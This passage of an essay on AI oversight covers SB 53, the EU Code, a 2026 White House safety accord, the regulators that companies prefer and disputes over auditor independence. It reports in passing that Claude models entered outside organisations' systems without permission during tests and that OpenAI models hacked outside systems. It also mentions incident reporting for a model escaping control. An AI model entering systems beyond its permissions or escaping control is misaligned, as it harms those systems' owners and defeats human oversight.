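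The fine is small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the stricter duties, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. If delaying a release costs more than that, the penalty for a single violation can't make the delay worthwhile, even if detection is certain. A large developer that did delay would have another motive, such as a sense of duty, concern for its reputation, or its own worries about the model. Costly compliance with SB 53 would therefore be a reasonable place for researchers to look for a sense of duty among AI companies.

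Kodama and Chen note that the European Commission expected signatories to comply with the Code from August 2025 but would start enforcing it only in August 2026. For that year, companies had the same rules and overseer as they would afterward, but no risk of a fine. If their testing and reporting barely changed when enforcement began, deterrence probably had not been driving them. The comparison is imperfect because companies knew the date in advance and may have prepared early, and AI models also changed a great deal during the year.

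Companies must report some incidents to both California and the European AI Office. If a model causes a death after escaping its developer's control, the company has 15 days to tell California and 10 days to tell the European AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are subject to both rules. Anyone with access to both sets of reports could check whether companies tell one overseer more than the other about the same event. This would hold the company and the event constant, but it would not isolate the effect of legitimacy because the penalties differ.

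Companies have also disclosed failures that outsiders might have missed. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These disclosures are some evidence of the highest level of acceptance. But a hacked organisation may discover the intrusion itself, which gives a company a reason to disclose it first, and outsiders don't know how many incidents remain undisclosed.

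OpenAI's safety record that September was mixed. The day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without an order from any overseer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Yet in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI had scored higher than any other company on its 2023 commitments.

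### The accord gets dates and a government task force

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Scribner and colleagues, told reporters that the companies' futures would be at stake if something went wrong. The accord had no timetable at first. Within a week, Trump announced a government body to deal with the subject, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary.

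In early December, the six signatories agreed on dates with this task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

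Neither date had passed by 6 December, so the accord had no compliance record yet. Any future record will need careful reading, because a company can meet all three December deadlines with a few appointments and a press release, and the wording on board meetings commits it only to an aim.

Meta will be the most informative case. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had already accepted outside evaluation under the EU Code, so hiring an auditor is a smaller change for them. Microsoft and Amazon can serve as a rough comparison group. If they also hire safety auditors that winter without having signed the accord, customers, investors or the EU may have influenced the companies more than the accord did. If they do not, that would be mild evidence that the accord had an effect.

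The accord's overseer has also changed since the companies signed. They agreed in September to police themselves, and by December they were negotiating dates with intelligence and White House officials. All six stayed in the accord, either because they did not mind the state's greater role or because they thought it unwise to leave.

### The overseer each company would choose

The companies' own proposals show what they want from an overseer when nobody is pressing them to accept someone else's text. The table draws mainly on Pielemeier and colleagues, who did not cover Amazon, xAI or Mistral.

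| Company | Preferred overseer | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency, with an international standards body | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI as the government's main tester, with state laws as a bridge to a national standard | Not addressed |
| Google | A Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), funded by industry and supervised by government | No general power to block; developers certify their own models |
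| Microsoft | A licensing agency, proposed in 2023 | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Direct cooperation with the US government while a model is still in training | No; Meta opposes review before release |

All five give the American government a role, but they want it to do very different things. Under Google's plan, established audit firms would visit once a year and at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. Anthropic would have assessors assigned at random, which was also one of the changes in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. OpenAI supports state laws, even though companies usually complain about having to follow many different sets of rules.

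They made that complaint at the G7 summit in June 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the standards offer self-serving, since uniform rules preserve a uniform market, but recommends accepting it with enforcement added. It proposes following the example of the international standards on money laundering and bank capital, which are formally voluntary but costly to ignore.

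Statements like Altman's could express a sincere belief that elected governments have the right to decide, but critics see commercial self-interest in them. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that protect them from competitors. A negotiated slowdown, for instance, could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker conceded that Amodei was sincere but said his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

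Both could be true, and the proposals alone can't distinguish between them. Anthropic's plan is stronger evidence of belief because an agency with the power to block releases could block Anthropic's, though it could also block every other company's. How a company responded after its preferred overseer made a decision that seriously hurt it would be better evidence, but none of these overseers exists yet in the form the companies propose.

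Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*. The three companies then went ahead with SAFA without the government, hoping to launch it by early 2027. They apparently wanted the government's authority but could do without it. If they had thought that only a government was entitled to set such rules, they would have had more reason to wait.

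Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would run the regulator under either model the White House was considering that September.

### Who may audit the auditors' friends?

The shortage of independent experts has already led to disputes over who should audit AI companies. The main example is METR, which Anthropic has suggested as a possible outside evaluator and which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

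METR's critics, who include some White House officials and AI executives, say it is too close to the companies it would police. They also object that some of its people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has funded much research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

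METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former employees are well placed to judge what a model can do. Olson nonetheless reports that sceptics point to financial as well as personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Part of this disagreement may be about whether free use of the companies' models counts as funding. Many safety research groups accept such access for their analysis, and an auditor may need it to do the job, although a competitor may see it as a gift.

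In procedural justice terms, the complaint about company ties concerns neutrality. A developer that expects METR to favour Anthropic will see a test as less fair than if an evaluator without those ties ran it. The complaint about effective altruism concerns motives, because critics suspect that evaluators who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe will find signs of one. A company could raise either complaint even if METR's tests were good, whether sincerely or because it expects to do poorly.

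The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in being hired again. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review one another's models. They would have the expertise and no wish to be lenient, but they would also learn their competitors' secrets, and Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes the idea unlikely to work. People with connections in Washington have told Axios that they may start their own evaluation organisations.

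Even the literature on AI oversight comes from this same small group of people and organizations. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. Kodama and Chen's guide to the rules comes from METR. These ties don't make either document wrong, but a company looking for a reason to distrust the overseer could easily cite them.

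Smaller developers have a related objection to rules that the leading companies write. Cohere, a Canadian company, responded to the wave of proposals with a piece titled *Who gets to define the rules for AI*, which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of resistance from competitors. Cohere has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, the second round of White House commitments in 2023. It objects to who writes the rules, so this is one of the few cases in which a company that accepted similar duties from governments resists a particular source.

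Self-interest would lead Cohere to the same position, because rules written by larger competitors may favor those competitors. Whatever Cohere's motive, this is a problem for SAFA, because its founders might follow its standards while companies outside it regard them as orders from a rival.

### Washington, Beijing and a world inspectorate

The US government has rejected international overseers more bluntly than any company has. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He objected to international bodies making the rules, regardless of their content. A year later, 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight of the most capable models, and Altman told the Security Council that such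 models needed both national and international standards.

American AI companies may therefore be more open to an international overseer than their government is. But they risk little by praising international inspections while the US government blocks them, because they know no inspectors will come.

Trump has given a different reason for limiting cooperation with China. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump said he had not wanted to do more because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasts his remarks with the progress at the summit. Unlike Kratsios's argument about who has the right to make rules for Americans, Trump's was about keeping a lead and could change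 if the lead did.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement creates an overseer. An incident channel lets each government warn the other but gives neither the power to inspect or forbid anything, which may be why both could accept it.

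Anthropic wants to go further, and its proposals include a treaty with China to slow the development of AI that improves itself. The model is SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The treaty would need verification. Its limits would probably reach American developers as federal law, so the companies would answer to the US government for a commitment it had made to China.
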